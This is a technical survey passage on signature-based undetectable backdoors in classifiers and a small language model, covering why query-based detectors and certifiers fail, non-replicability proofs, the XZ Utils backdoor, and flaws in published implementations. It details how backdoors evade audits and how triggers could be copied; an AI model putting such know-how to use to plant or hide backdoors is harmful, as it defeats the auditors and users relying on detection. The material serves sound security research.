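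The most common assumption is that one trigger works on many inputs. *AEVA* (2021) describes itself as a first step towards detecting backdoors from predicted labels alone, and reports trouble with large triggers and backdoors that target several labels. In *DeBackdoor* (2025), Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues extended the search from small patches to blended patterns, warped images and other templates. Their program starts with a random trigger, applies it to a small batch of clean pictures, and measures how far the outputs move towards a target label. It then alters the trigger a little, keeps any improvement, and sometimes accepts a worse version to avoid getting stuck.

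The measurement has to reward partial progress. For each picture, let δ be the probability that the model gives the target label minus the highest probability it gives any other label. The program averages 1/(1 + e^(−λδ)) over the batch. With a very large λ, this average is the share of pictures that get the target label, while a moderate λ also gives credit for coming close. In tests with a warping attack, the best triggers found for backdoored models scored at least 97.8% on average, compared with at most 48.1% for clean models.

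Popovic and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily evade this search, since every backdoored model must have a trigger with a high success rate. The signature backdoor is a counterexample. Activate always succeeds, but each signature is valid only for its own message, so a fixed pattern stamped on a batch of pictures affects h̃ just as it affects h.

DeBackdoor has two ways to catch attacks whose triggers vary from picture to picture, but neither works on the signature backdoor. The first is to search for the settings of the fixed rule that generates the triggers. Here the setting is the signing key, and the search gives no sign of progress, because signatures made with an almost correct key fail just as completely as random bits. The second is to find simpler triggers that the network learned as a by-product of training on the varied ones. The signature backdoor has none, because the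 trainer writes the signature check directly into the network.

Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, study how much a detector can learn from failed guesses. They allow unlimited computation and count only queries. In one example, the detector knows that it faces one of 24 possible models, each with its own trigger from a public list. They built two such families of models. The best strategy needs 4 queries in one family and 7 in the other, although each trigger succeeds equally often in both. The difference comes from the labels that failed guesses return, which help the detector narrow down which model it faces. If the detector learns only whether it hit the target label, it needs 23 queries in either family, which means trying nearly every trigger.

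A detector can only guess at inputs that trigger the signature backdoor, however many labels or probabilities the classifier returns. A failed guess returns the clean classifier's answer, which carries no information about the key. In the parity version, each failed query rules out exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible values of v.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) is about detecting backdoors that have no trigger pattern. A provider secretly adds unrelated natural pictures to one class, for instance fruit and vegetables labelled "horse". A consumer-protection authority poses as an ordinary customer and orders a model, specifying the data and the training recipe. The authority has already trained 14 clean and 14 poisoned models. It compares the delivered model's outputs with those of its clean models on a set of pictures, and flags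 the model if the median distance is too large.

The method assumes that the trigger pictures are natural and unlike the training data, and that learning them changes how the model treats other pictures. It worked very well under those conditions. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, ordinary test pictures gave a J of 1.00 when the authority requested training against adversarial examples. K-Arm, a detector that searches for small triggers, scored about 0 on the same models.

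The provider can try to evade detection by training the poisoned model to imitate a clean one. In an experiment that mixed such models with ordinary poisoned ones, J was 0.48 with test pictures and 0.72 with pictures that the authority generated by working backwards through the delivered model, which requires access to the model's internals.

None of these pictures would expose a signature backdoor. The backdoored model gives the same outputs as the clean model inside it on every picture the authority can feasibly produce, so it gets the same distance score as an honest model. Working backwards through the network doesn't help either, since that would require forging a signature. But Berta and colleagues also let the authority prescribe the architecture, and an authority that examines the delivered network could notice the added circuit.

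More elaborate analysis of the outputs can't get around the theorem. *ArcGen* (2025) feeds a model's answers to chosen queries into a second network trained to judge whether the model has a backdoor, but h and h̃ would give that network the same answers. Knowing the type of attack doesn't help either. *BlackMirror* (2026), a detector for text-to-image models, assumes that the defender knows which types are possible, but undetectability is already defined against detectors given everything about the design except the key.

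The theorem does not cover some methods that resemble query-based detection. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) sends values directly into a network's final layers, which requires more than black-box access. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) examines pictures as users submit them, and these may include real backdoored inputs.

### Certifying robustness

A robustness certificate guarantees that no change below a certain size will alter a classifier's answer. Goldwasser and colleagues describe undetectable backdoors as a significant roadblock to such certificates. Suppose an ideal training procedure produces classifiers that keep the same label within a distance of √(n + 1) around typical inputs. Snoogle follows the procedure and then attaches the signature check. Every input now has an altered version within that distance that gets whichever label Snoogle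 wants.

If a certifier that can only make queries certifies 99% of the classifiers from the honest procedure, it also certifies 99% of Snoogle's, up to a negligible difference, and each of those certificates is false. It can avoid false certificates by refusing to certify any classifier, but then it's useless. The argument doesn't depend on how the certifier chooses its queries or how the training procedure achieves robustness, so it also applies to methods nobody has invented yet.

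This argument doesn't apply to a certifier that reads the weights. Such certifiers typically calculate a limit on how much the output can change within the given distance, taking every unit of the network into account. For h̃, the calculation has to allow for the signature check outputting 1. A certifier that never issues a false certificate can't rule this out, because valid signatures exist, so it doesn't issue one for h̃, even if it hasn't found a signature.

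Such calculations are often too cautious and may also refuse to certify a robust network that has no backdoor. This is a practical weakness of the certifiers and isn't caused by the signature construction. Goldwasser and colleagues need their separate white-box constructions to obstruct certifiers that read weights, and those constructions apply only to particular training methods. The argument also concerns certificates for the classifier as delivered. A client who modifies it first, for instance by smoothing, certifies a different function.

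### Signatures as a defence

A client could settle for a weaker guarantee, under which altered inputs that fool the classifier may exist but no efficient attacker can find them. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) used signatures to show that this is possible for some tasks. They start with any classifier h that has error rate α and is vulnerable to small changes in its input. Each input x comes with a signature on x and a freshly generated verification key. They encode the key with an error-correcting code, so it can be recovered even if an attacker changes up to a fixed fraction of the encoded bits.

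The new classifier recovers the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it outputs h(x); otherwise it rejects the input. To make it accept an altered x, an attacker must forge a signature or substitute a different key. Forging is computationally infeasible, and substituting the key takes more changes than the attacker is allowed. Efficient attackers therefore succeed with probability at most α plus a negligible amount, even if they may change a number of bits proportional to n. An attacker with unlimited computing power could forge the signature, and would need only the few changes that fool h, plus enough to overwrite a short signature.

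Some classifiers can't refuse to answer, such as one that reads traffic signs for a moving car. For such classifiers, Garg and colleagues designed an artificial task where the correct label is 1 if the input carries a valid signature and 0 if it doesn't. The input contains n copies of the signature, so an attacker can't spoil them all within the allowed number of changes. Efficient attackers have a negligible chance of success, while attackers with unlimited computing power can fool the classifier on half of all inputs.

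Both constructions change the task by adding signatures to the data. In practice, a camera could do this by signing its pictures, but ordinary pictures have no signatures. Garg and colleagues leave open whether natural problems such as image classification allow the same kind of protection.

Garg and colleagues use the same signature check, but their classifier gives its normal answer only when the signature is valid, whereas in the backdoored classifier a valid signature overrides the normal answer. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the results are still similar in one respect, because if the clean classifier is robust, the backdoored one also has adversarial examples that nobody without the key can find efficiently.

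Snoogle's program could therefore count as robust under Garg and colleagues' definition. The attacker in their definition can query the classifier and draw examples, but had no part in training it and knows no secret about it. They suggest developing certificates that consider only efficient attackers. Such a certificate could correctly describe Snoogle's program as safe from everyone except Snoogle and the people it helps, but those are the attackers the bank needs to worry about.

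### What the proof assumes

The central assumption is that unforgeable signatures exist, which is true if one-way functions exist. The claim about the full description needs some assumption of this kind. Garg and colleagues proved that if efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones at finding adversarial examples, then some problems whose solutions are easy to check must be hard to solve even on average. The claim about queries alone needs no such assumption, as the parity check shows.

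In the proof, F also trains its own classifier, which requires labelled examples. If no efficient program can generate them, the signature scheme must remain unforgeable even when the forger is given a supply of examples. For the bank, this means assuming that loan applications don't help anyone forge signatures. Garg and colleagues include a similar condition in their own proof. The trainer must also generate the keys with good randomness and independently of h, because a detector might guess a predictable key. The detector must see only the classifier's outputs, not response times or other people's backdoored inputs.

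Quantum computers threaten Ed25519, other elliptic-curve schemes and RSA, because Shor's algorithm would let a large enough machine calculate the signing key from the verification key. InternetUA's *Вчені оцінили злом криптографії біткоїна квантовим компʼютером в 62 хвилини* (2026) reports an estimate by the French company Alice & Bob and its co-authors that a quantum computer with about 29,600 qubits, its basic units, could take 62 minutes to break the curve that protects Bitcoin. The estimate assumes qubits that go about a century without one type of error, and no existing machine meets the requirements. IonQ, which builds quantum computers, estimated that breaking 256-bit elliptic-curve signatures would take under 26 days with 20,000 qubits.

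Such a machine would help someone who has read the network, who could take vk from it, calculate sk and produce backdoored inputs at will. It would not help a detector with only black-box access, because the detector does not have vk.

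## Why seeing backdoored inputs does not let an observer make new ones

Every time Snoogle sells its profile-cleaning service, other people get to see a backdoored input. The customer has both the original application and the cleaned one, and the bank keeps a copy of whatever the customer submits. If a customer could work out from these how to clean another application, they could buy one profile and then compete with Snoogle. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing backdoored inputs does not help an observer without the signing key to make new ones. An attacker with such a backdoor can hand out backdoored inputs and still control the supply.

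### A signed backdoor in ordinary software

A real backdoor included the same precaution. XZ Utils is a set of compression programs, and some Linux systems load its library into OpenSSH, which handles remote logins. In March 2024 the software developer Andres Freund reported hidden code in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Patrakov (2024), in *Re*, a reply to Freund's report on a security mailing list, passed on a preliminary analysis by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda. The hidden code intercepts one step of the login and extracts a command from the key the visitor presents. It checks a signature on the command against a fixed key for Ed448, an elliptic-curve signature scheme. If the signature is valid, the server runs the command. Otherwise the login continues as usual, so Valsorda concluded that, barring a bug in the backdoor, nobody could write a reliable scanner to find infected servers over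 the network.

Securelist's *XZ backdoor*, Kaspersky's detailed analysis of the code, confirms the signature check. The library contains only the public key, stored one bit at a time across 456 machine instructions, and uses part of that key to decrypt incoming commands. Anyone who extracts the key can therefore read a captured command but can't issue a new one. The signed data includes a fingerprint of the server's own key, so a command captured on one server fails on every other. According to rya.nc's *xz valid n*, the signature check is meant to keep anyone but the attacker from using the backdoor.

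The XZ Utils backdoor has the same design as the signature backdoor, but in a server instead of a classifier. Andres Freund found it because logins took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The proof that the signature backdoor is undetectable doesn't cover response times.

### The real world and the ideal world

To define non-replicability, Goldwasser and colleagues compare two situations. In the real world, an observer receives the full description of the backdoored classifier h̃, including the verification key. The observer may also choose inputs one at a time, seeing the backdoored version of each before choosing the next. This is more than any one customer gets, so the definition also covers customers who pool their purchases. In the ideal world, the observer receives the same description but no backdoored inputs.

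In both worlds the observer must submit a pair of inputs (x\*, x̃\*) and succeeds if they are close together and get different labels:

‖x\* − x̃\*‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x\*) ≠ h̃(x̃\*).

Write p_real and p_ideal for the chances of success. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient observer in the real world, there is an efficient observer in the ideal world such that

p_real − p_ideal is at most negligible in n.

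Cryptographers often show that some information is useless by proving, as here, that a person without it can do just as well. The condition doesn't use an absolute value, because it doesn't matter if the ideal observer does better.

A simpler definition would require that no efficient observer can find such a pair at all. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this may be impossible to satisfy, because the classifier may have adversarial examples unrelated to the backdoor. With the bank's program, for example, an observer can change an approved application into a rejected one, one bit at a time. At some step the label changes, and the applications just before and after that step differ in a single bit. The observer can find this pair without Snoogle's help, so the comparison prevents it from counting against the backdoor.

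The comparison has a weakness. If the ideal observer can find one application with each label, the same walk between them always succeeds, so p_ideal is 1. The difference then can't exceed zero, and every backdoor passes, however easy it is to copy. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest considering a robust training procedure, whose classifiers have no natural adversarial examples. The ideal observer would then have almost no chance of success, so for a backdoor to pass, the real observer must have almost none either. However, any classifier that uses both labels has close pairs with different labels somewhere in its input space, even if none lies near a realistic input.

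The comparison is stronger if a referee draws x\* from the population of ordinary inputs and the observer chooses only x̃\*. A robust classifier then keeps p_ideal low, as the robust example is meant to show, because the observer can no longer move x\* to a distant decision boundary. The proof below also works for this version.

### A gap in the rule against reuse

The definition must rule out resubmitting a backdoored input that the observer was given. Suppose the observer requests a backdoored version x̃₁ of x₁, changes one unimportant bit of x₁ to get x\*, and submits x\* with x̃₁. The pair is new and its labels differ, but the observer has not made a new backdoored input. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore require that the submitted backdoored input, x̃\*, differ from every backdoored input the observer received.

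This rule restricts only the second input in the pair. An observer who has x₁ and x̃₁ can submit them in reverse, as (x̃₁, x₁). The rule allows this because the second input is now the original. The inputs are still the same distance apart, and their labels still differ. A single request therefore gives p_real = 1 for any backdoor.

Whether this breaks the definition depends on p_ideal. The non-replicability theorem is stated for every training procedure, including one that always returns a program that rejects all loan applications. The backdoored version of that program approves only applications with a valid signature, and the ideal observer can't make one. So although the observer has learned nothing, p_ideal is negligible while p_real is 1, and the signature backdoor fails the definition as worded.

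The natural fix is to require that neither x\* nor x̃\* be a backdoored input the observer received, which excludes the reversed pair. The problem doesn't arise in the version with a referee, because the observer has no control over the first input in the pair.

Later papers have not made this repair. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, repeat the one-sided rule in a footnote to their formal definition. Their informal version drops the comparison and requires that no efficient algorithm can use known inputs and their backdoored versions to generate "a new pair". Read literally, this brings back the earlier trick, because x₁ with one bit changed forms a new pair with x̃₁. van Harskamp's master's thesis, *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models* (2025), describes the property informally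 and without pairs, as being unable to craft another backdoored input from those already given, so the order of a pair doesn't matter.

In the 2022 paper's definition for classifiers with graded outputs, the observer also names a target output and succeeds if h̃(x̃\*) is within β of it. This definition has a separate gap, because the observer can submit any input as both x\* and x̃\* and name its current output as the target. The definition should also require that the output on x\* be far from the target.

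These are faults of wording. With the repaired rule, the argument that Goldwasser and colleagues gave for their construction goes through.

### The proof

The first step shows that the real observer can't submit an input with a valid signature, except with negligible probability. Suppose some observer A could. We can then build a forger F, which receives the verification key vk and may request signatures on messages of its choice:

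1. F trains a clean classifier h, attaches the signature check with vk, and gives A the full description of the result.
2. When A asks for a backdoored version of an input, F takes its first part w and picks the bit y for the required label. It requests a signature σ on w‖y and gives A the input (w, y, σ).
3. When A submits its pair, F runs Verify on both inputs. If one of them has a valid signature, F submits that message and signature as its forgery.

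The repaired rule guarantees that the forgery counts. A backdoored input consists only of a message w‖y and a signature σ. If A produces a backdoored input that it did not receive from F, then F did not receive that message and signature together from the challenger. F therefore wins the strong unforgeability game, which it can do with only negligible probability.

Unlike the forger in the proof about queries, F must obtain a signature for every backdoored input that A requests, and A largely controls the message being signed. The signature scheme must therefore be secure even against a forger that can get signatures on messages of its choice.

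The second step builds the ideal observer, who has the description of h̃ and nothing else. This observer can't request backdoored inputs from Snoogle, so it takes Snoogle's place:

1. It generates its own key pair (sk′, vk′).
2. It replaces vk with vk′ in the description of h̃. The result is a backdoored classifier h̃′ whose signing key it knows.
3. It runs A on h̃′ and uses sk′ to answer every request for a backdoored input.
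4. It submits whatever pair A submits.

Backdoor generates the keys independently of h, so h̃′ with its new keys has exactly the same distribution as a classifier from Snoogle. A therefore can't detect the exchange, and it finds a close pair with different labels under h̃′ with probability p_real.

The last step is to show that this pair also works for the original h̃. By the first step, neither input has a valid signature under vk′, except with negligible probability. So h̃′ labels each input as the clean classifier h does, and the two labels differ. The inputs almost certainly have no valid signature under the original vk either, because A never received that key or anything made with it. Hence h̃ also agrees with h on both inputs, and the pair works for h̃ too. The ideal observer therefore succeeds with probability at least p_real minus a negligible amount.

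The original version of the proof checks only the second input for a signature. If A submits the reversed pair (x̃₁, x₁), the signature in x̃₁ is valid under vk′ but has no effect on h̃, so the pair that worked on h̃′ may fail on h̃. Excluding received inputs from both positions in the pair fixes this.

Researchers studied the XZ backdoor in the same way, by replacing the author's public key with their own in a copy of the library. They could then send that copy as many valid commands as they liked, but this gave them no way to command a server running the original. Snoogle's customers are in the same position, because they could learn no more about making new backdoored inputs from their purchases than from experimenting on a copy with their own keys.

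Reading the network doesn't help an observer make new backdoored inputs, because it contains the verification key vk but not the signing key. Kalavasis and colleagues remark that their own backdoor is non-replicable only if the trainer obfuscates the network (rewrites it so that its workings are hard to understand), because otherwise anyone who inspected it would see the secret signing key. But the circuit they define checks signatures with only the public verification key, so it doesn't contain the signing key.

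### Why one signature must not lead to another

ECDSA lacks strong unforgeability because anyone can turn one of its signatures into a second valid signature on the same message. Stern, Pointcheval and colleagues explain how in *Flaws in Applying Proof Methodologies to Signature Schemes*.

An ECDSA signature is a pair of numbers (r, s). The calculations use a group of points on a curve, and the number of points in this group is a prime q. To check a signature, the verifier hashes the message to a number e and calculates the point

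R = (e/s)·g + (r/s)·Y,

where g is a fixed point, Y is the verification key, and the divisions are modulo q. The signature is valid if the number derived from R's horizontal coordinate equals r. Replacing s with q − s turns R into its mirror image −R. The two points have the same horizontal coordinate, so (r, q − s) is valid as well. Nobody needs a key to calculate it.

As a small example of the reflection, let q = 23, Y = 4·g, e = 7 and r = 3, so that R = ((7 + 3 × 4)/s)·g = (19/s)·g. If s = 5, then 1/s is 14, because 5 × 14 = 70 leaves the remainder 1 when divided by 23. So R = (19 × 14)·g = 266·g = 13·g. If s = 23 − 5 = 18, then 1/s is 9, and R = (19 × 9)·g = 171·g = 10·g. These two points are mirror images because 13 + 10 = 23.

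Suppose Snoogle had built its backdoor with ECDSA. A customer with the cleaned application (w, y, (r, s)) could calculate (w, y, (r, q − s)), a different input that the bank's program would also approve. This new input differs from the customer's original application in at most n + 1 positions, so the two would form a successful pair and the backdoor would be replicable.

The damage to Snoogle would be small. The new application has the same w and y as the old one, so it is for the same person and differs only in the digits that hold the signature. Nobody could use it to clean someone else's application, so ordinary unforgeability is enough to protect Snoogle's business, though the theorem requires strong unforgeability. The second signature would be more useful to a customer whose bank blocks exact copies of applications it knows are backdoored.

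Definitions of signature security have caused confusion about whether a second signature on an old message counts as a forgery, and Stern and colleagues insist that a definition specify this. They examined a published security proof for ECDSA which implied that nobody could derive a second signature from the first. The proof was correct, but it applied to an idealised group in which a point and its mirror image have no visible connection. On the actual curve the connection is visible, and anyone can use it to derive the second signature.

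A verifier can prevent the problem in ECDSA by accepting only the smaller of s and q − s. Zellic's *ECDSA signature verification does not enforce that s is less than half* describes this as the rule in a Bitcoin standard and reports that another blockchain project's code did not enforce it.

Ed25519 and Ed448 need a similar check. Their signatures contain a number S, and adding the group's size ℓ to S does not affect whether the verifier's equation holds. The reference program in *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017) therefore rejects any S that is not smaller than ℓ. A message in Tor Project's *HS desc replay protection and ed25519 malleability* notes that two other implementations seem to check only the top three bits of S, which often leaves room for S + ℓ. *EdDSA verifier accepts non-canonical S plus the group order* (werner, August 2026)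 describes a verifier with no such check, which accepted an altered signature in a test. A backdoor built on one of these verifiers would fail the definition of non-replicability, although the full standard includes the necessary check.

### What the signature must cover

The proof also relied on a backdoored input containing only the message and the signature. If Snoogle signed only w and not y, anyone who obtained a cleaned application (w, 0, σ) could change it to (w, 1, σ), and the program would reject the application, even though Snoogle had sold it as certain to be approved.

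Van Harskamp faced the same problem with text inputs. His program treats the last 256 characters of a text as the signature and the rest as the message. The last character of the message determines the output, and the signature covers it because it is part of the message. He explains that with a separate, unsigned output character, anyone could have changed that character in a backdoored text to get the other output.

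The same reasoning applies to any part of the input the signature does not cover. If Snoogle signed only the loan amount and the income, one cleaned application would work for every customer with that amount and income. The image implementation that signs a short text instead of the whole picture has this weakness.

Unsigned details can also be much less obvious. If the signs of real-valued coordinates hold the bits of the signature, the signed message must include the magnitudes of those coordinates. Otherwise an observer could change a coordinate from 0.30 to 0.31, keep its sign, and have a new input with the old signature. A similar problem can arise in text that stores the signature in hexadecimal, which uses the letters a to f as digits. A program that reads "a" and "A" as the same digit would accept several spellings of one signature, and each spelling would count as a new backdoored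 input. Like the second ECDSA signature, such changes are harmless to Snoogle's business but break the definition.

### Using the same input again

Non-replicability does not prevent replay, in which an observer submits the same backdoored input again. The classifier is a fixed function, so it gives that input the same label every time. The definition permits replay because the observer already has the input.

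Whether someone else can reuse a backdoored input depends on what it contains. A backdoored loan application includes the customer's name, income and address, all covered by the signature, so it is of no use to anyone else. A picture or an advertising message may not identify its sender. If Snoogle sold a backdoored message that gets past a spam filter, the buyer could send it repeatedly and pass it on to others.

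An attacker can limit replay by signing something that changes. If loan applications include the date and the bank checks it, a cleaned application stops working at midnight, because correcting the date would invalidate the signature. The XZ backdoor limited replay in a similar way by including a fingerprint of the server's key in the signed data. Its main signature check covers the command and the server but nothing specific to the connection, so somebody who recorded a command could probably run it again on the same server. Valsorda's term "unreplayable" therefore seems too strong for this check. In a later stage of the backdoor, the signature also covers an identifier for the current session, which prevents such replay.

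A captured backdoored input also helps an observer detect the backdoor. Suppose an auditor who can only make queries obtains a cleaned application. Flipping any one of its bits makes the signature invalid, so the program gives the clean classifier's answer. If the clean classifier would reject all these altered versions, the auditor sees that the approval depends on every bit, which is strong evidence that something is wrong. The proof of undetectability doesn't cover a detector that has a backdoored input. Each sale therefore risks revealing that the backdoor exists, even though it doesn't help anyone make another backdoored input.

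The auditor may still have trouble convincing a court, because the bank could have put its own verification key into the program and signed some applications itself, as the ideal observer does in the proof. The captured application is evidence against Snoogle only if the bank can also show that the program is the one Snoogle delivered.

### Backdoors that one example gives away

Most simpler designs lack this protection. Anyone who reads the network or has enough backdoored inputs can learn the target vector v of the parity check described earlier. Kalavasis and colleagues give an even simpler example, in which the classifier checks for a fixed password in the least significant bits of the input. A single backdoored input contains the whole password, so anyone who has one can copy the password into any other input.

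A trainer can keep anyone who reads the network from recovering the password by storing only the output of a one-way calculation on it. The classifier repeats the calculation on each input and compares the results. But the first customer to buy a backdoored input still receives the password with it. Kalavasis and colleagues use a one-way check like this in their construction, and add a signature check specifically to make the backdoor non-replicable.

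The constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues that withstand inspection of the weights have the same weakness. Their backdoor key is a secret vector bk, and for one of these constructions the activation step is simply

x′ = x + bk.

A customer who knows both x and x′ can subtract x from x′ and add the difference to any other input. The bank sees only x′, so it would also have to find out or guess x, the original application. Goldwasser and colleagues call this backdoor "highly replicable".

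| How the input activates the backdoor | Can someone who reads the model make new backdoored inputs? | Can someone who sees backdoored inputs make new ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Parities match a stored vector | Yes | Yes, after one if the blocks are known, otherwise after enough of them |
| Contains a password stored in the model | Yes | Yes, after one |
| Contains a password stored only in one-way form | No | Yes, after one |
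| Differs from the original by a fixed secret vector | No | Yes, after one whose original is known |
| Carries a valid signature on the rest of the input | No | No |

The formal definition doesn't fully match the last column. The parity check passes the comparison, because the ideal observer can already read v in the network and gains nothing from examples. For the signature backdoor, the first step of the proof shows that no efficient observer in either world can produce an input with a new valid signature, which is more than the comparison requires.

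It is less clear what non-replicability should mean for language models. Kalavasis and colleagues hide the trigger in the wording of a prompt, for instance in a pattern of deliberate typos. A prompt has no obvious equivalent of the least significant bits, which they would need to separate the message from the signature. They therefore leave the signature out of this version and rely on a secret value alone, so anyone who can extract that value from one triggering prompt can hide it in others. Van Harskamp did attach signatures to text, but this added 256 conspicuous characters to the end of each input.

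## What has been built and measured

The 2022 paper contains proofs but no implementation. Van Harskamp attached signature checks to a small language model in March 2025, and Ngo and colleagues attached them to image classifiers that September. Both describe their work as the first of its kind.

An earlier simulation used the same layout with a much weaker check. *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bajcsy and Bros, 2024) presents a web page where visitors train a tiny network to separate blue dots from orange ones and then plant a backdoor in it. For simplicity, the backdoor uses a checksum instead of a signature. The program adds up the character codes of the digits in a dot's horizontal coordinate and divides the sum by 256. If the remainder equals the secret key, the dot's label flips. When the key was set to 113, the checksums of 13 ordinary test dots matched it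 by accident, and those dots changed colour.

### Image classifiers

Ngo and colleagues hid a message in the lowest bits of a small square in one corner of the picture, and its signature in the lowest bits of a larger square. They measured accuracy with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on pictures from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. To test an invalid signature, they put the hidden data in the wrong place.

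| Pictures | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, clean network | 92.26% | 80.11% |
| Hidden data in the wrong place | 92.29% | 80.11% |
| Hidden data in the right place | 0.80% | 1.03% |

The clean network also scored 92.29% on the altered pictures, so the rise from 92.26% comes from the altered bits, not the added check. Ed25519 and the post-quantum scheme Dilithium2 gave identical accuracies on ImageNet.

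The last row should read 0%. The hidden message contains the picture's true label, and a valid signature makes the program move the highest score to the class numbered one lower, so every answer should be wrong. Ngo and colleagues don't explain the reported 0.80%, but their program may subtract one from the network's own prediction instead of the true label. This would correct any answer that was exactly one class too high. The network errs on 7.71% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. If those errors fall evenly on the nine wrong classes, about 0.86% of all pictures would be corrected, which is close to the reported figure.

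These accuracies show that the decoder, the signature check and the selector work together, but they aren't evidence that the backdoor is undetectable. A network with a simple password check would have scored just as well, since ordinary test pictures don't contain the password. The evidence for undetectability is the proof, which applies only to programs that meet its conditions.

The experiments also measured the added running time, which the theory does not specify. With Dilithium2 on ImageNet, decoding the message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as ResNet-18 needs to classify a picture. The relative delay was smaller for ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, which are larger and take longer to classify a picture. Ngo and colleagues attribute the delay to the step that reads the hidden bits out of the picture, and suggest running it in parallel or hiding the data more efficiently.

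The backdoored models were timed only on pictures that triggered the backdoor. However, the algorithm has to extract and check a signature from every picture, so ordinary pictures should be delayed as well. A client could notice the delay without finding a backdoored input.

### Copying the hidden bits

Ngo and colleagues sign only a short text and the true label, not the rest of the picture. The square that holds this message is at most 7 × 7 pixels, which gives 147 least significant bits, or room for 18 characters. A 256-bit hash of the picture wouldn't fit, so nothing in the message ties the signature to a particular picture.

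An observer can therefore reuse the signature. Suppose a customer buys a backdoored picture of a cat. The program labels it a bird, because "bird" comes just before "cat" in CIFAR-10's numbering. The customer then replaces the lowest bit of every value in a photograph of a truck with the corresponding bit from the cat picture. The program finds the same message and signature in the same places, accepts them, and labels the truck a bird.

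No value in the truck picture changes by more than 1 on the scale from 0 to 255. The customer doesn't need the signing key, or even the positions of the two squares, because copying all the lowest bits also copies both squares. Someone who has read the network can copy only the squares and make a smaller change. One purchase is enough to misclassify pictures of anything except birds. With one backdoored picture from each of the ten classes, the customer could choose any output.

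Ngo and colleagues nevertheless claim that their backdoor is non-replicable, and they adapt the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues. The original proof counts any new backdoored input as a forgery, which is correct when an input consists only of a message and its signature. Ngo and colleagues let the message be just one feature of the input, but their proof still assumes that a new picture must contain a new pair of message and signature. The truck picture is a counterexample, because it is a new picture that contains an old pair.

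The paper's theorem states that a non-replicable backdoor exists for every training procedure. The 2022 construction supports this, but the backdoor in the paper's program for pictures is replicable. Signing the rest of the picture as well could fix this without lengthening the signature, because Ed25519 and Dilithium2 signatures have a fixed length regardless of message size. The flaw doesn't affect undetectability by queries.

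### A small language model

Van Harskamp used a version of TinyBERT, a small language model, that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning, from 0 to 1. In his first version of the backdoor, ordinary code alongside the model hashes the text with SHA-256, a standard hash function, and checks a 1,024-bit RSA signature. If the signature is valid, the code outputs 0 or 1, depending on whether the numeric code of the message's last character is even or odd.

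Anyone who opens this program can see the signature check. For a second version, van Harskamp therefore wrote the check as a neural network, which limited his choice of signature scheme. He rejected the lattice scheme from the 2022 paper's appendix because he found no existing implementation, and Dilithium because its verification needs many operations besides matrix multiplication. He chose Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV), which accepts a signature if it solves 32 quadratic equations:

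sᵀPₖs = mₖ for every k from 1 to 32.

Here s is the signature, a list of 96 bytes, and mₖ is the k-th byte of the message's hash. The matrices Pₖ form the verification key. The calculations use a finite field with 256 elements, in which addition is bitwise XOR and multiplication uses a stored table of 65,536 entries. A valid signature always produces the output 1, so an attacker can make the classifier label any two sentences as equivalent but can't make it label equivalent sentences as different.

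Van Harskamp averaged the running times over ten runs:

| Model | Time |
|---|---|
| Clean TinyBERT | 0.487 s |
| With the RSA check | 0.460 s |
| With the UOV check as a network | 3.237 s |

The RSA version's measured lead of 0.027 seconds over the clean model must come from variation between runs, because the RSA version does everything the clean model does and then checks a signature. The RSA check takes too little time for this test to measure. The UOV version took 2.750 seconds longer than the clean model. Hashing accounts for 2.217 seconds of this, or 81%, and the rest of the check for about half a second.

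The thesis gives the amount of text in each run as 10 sentence pairs in the main text and 100 in the table's caption, so the UOV version added either 0.27 or 0.027 seconds per pair. Van Harskamp expects the time added by the check to matter less on larger models, as Ngo and colleagues found with pictures. He reports no success rate for signed texts. He didn't measure accuracy on ordinary texts either, but reasons correctly that it can't change, because those texts get TinyBERT's own answer.

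### A hash without a proof

The UOV version also needs a hash function in the form of a neural network. Van Harskamp adapted one from *One-way Hash Function Based on Neural Network* (Lian, Sun and Wang, 2007), which gives tests and informal arguments for the function's security but no proof. In the tests, changing a single bit of a message or of the secret key changed about half of the 128 output bits. The arguments rely on attackers not knowing the key, but in a backdoored model the numbers derived from that key are the network's weights, so anyone who reads the network has them.

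The hash scrambles numbers between 0 and 1 by applying a function f at least 50 times, with a setting q that determines the function's shape. Van Harskamp excluded the starting values 0, ½ and 1 because they all end at 0, which would give different texts the same hash. He also excluded q = 0.25 because numbers then shrank to 0 after 30 or more steps. He suspected that a symmetry caused this.

Computer arithmetic offers a more direct explanation. With q = 0.25, each step multiplies the number by 4 or −4 and adds a whole number, which removes two binary digits after the point. The program stores numbers with 53 significant binary digits, so they have usually run out after about 30 steps.

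A more serious weakness remains even if these values are excluded. Each unit in the hash's first layer condenses 16 bytes of text into a 64-bit number. Someone who knows the weights can try different 16-byte passages until two give the same number. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of passages, so this takes roughly 2³² (about four billion) tries, compared with about 2¹²⁸ for a good 256-bit hash.

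Two texts that differ only in such a passage have the same hash, so a signature on one is also valid on the other. A customer could order a backdoored version of the first text and copy its signature to the second. The UOV version is therefore replicable even if UOV itself is secure.

The RSA version doesn't have this weakness because it uses SHA-256. It may still have the harmless spelling problem described earlier because the Python function that reads its hexadecimal signatures accepts uppercase and lowercase letters.

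### Implementations from 2026

Published implementations from 2026 focus instead on backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who reads the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) implements backdoors hidden in the weights of trained networks and credits Ngo and colleagues with extending the signature construction to images. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also targets modern networks and describes the signature check only as earlier work.

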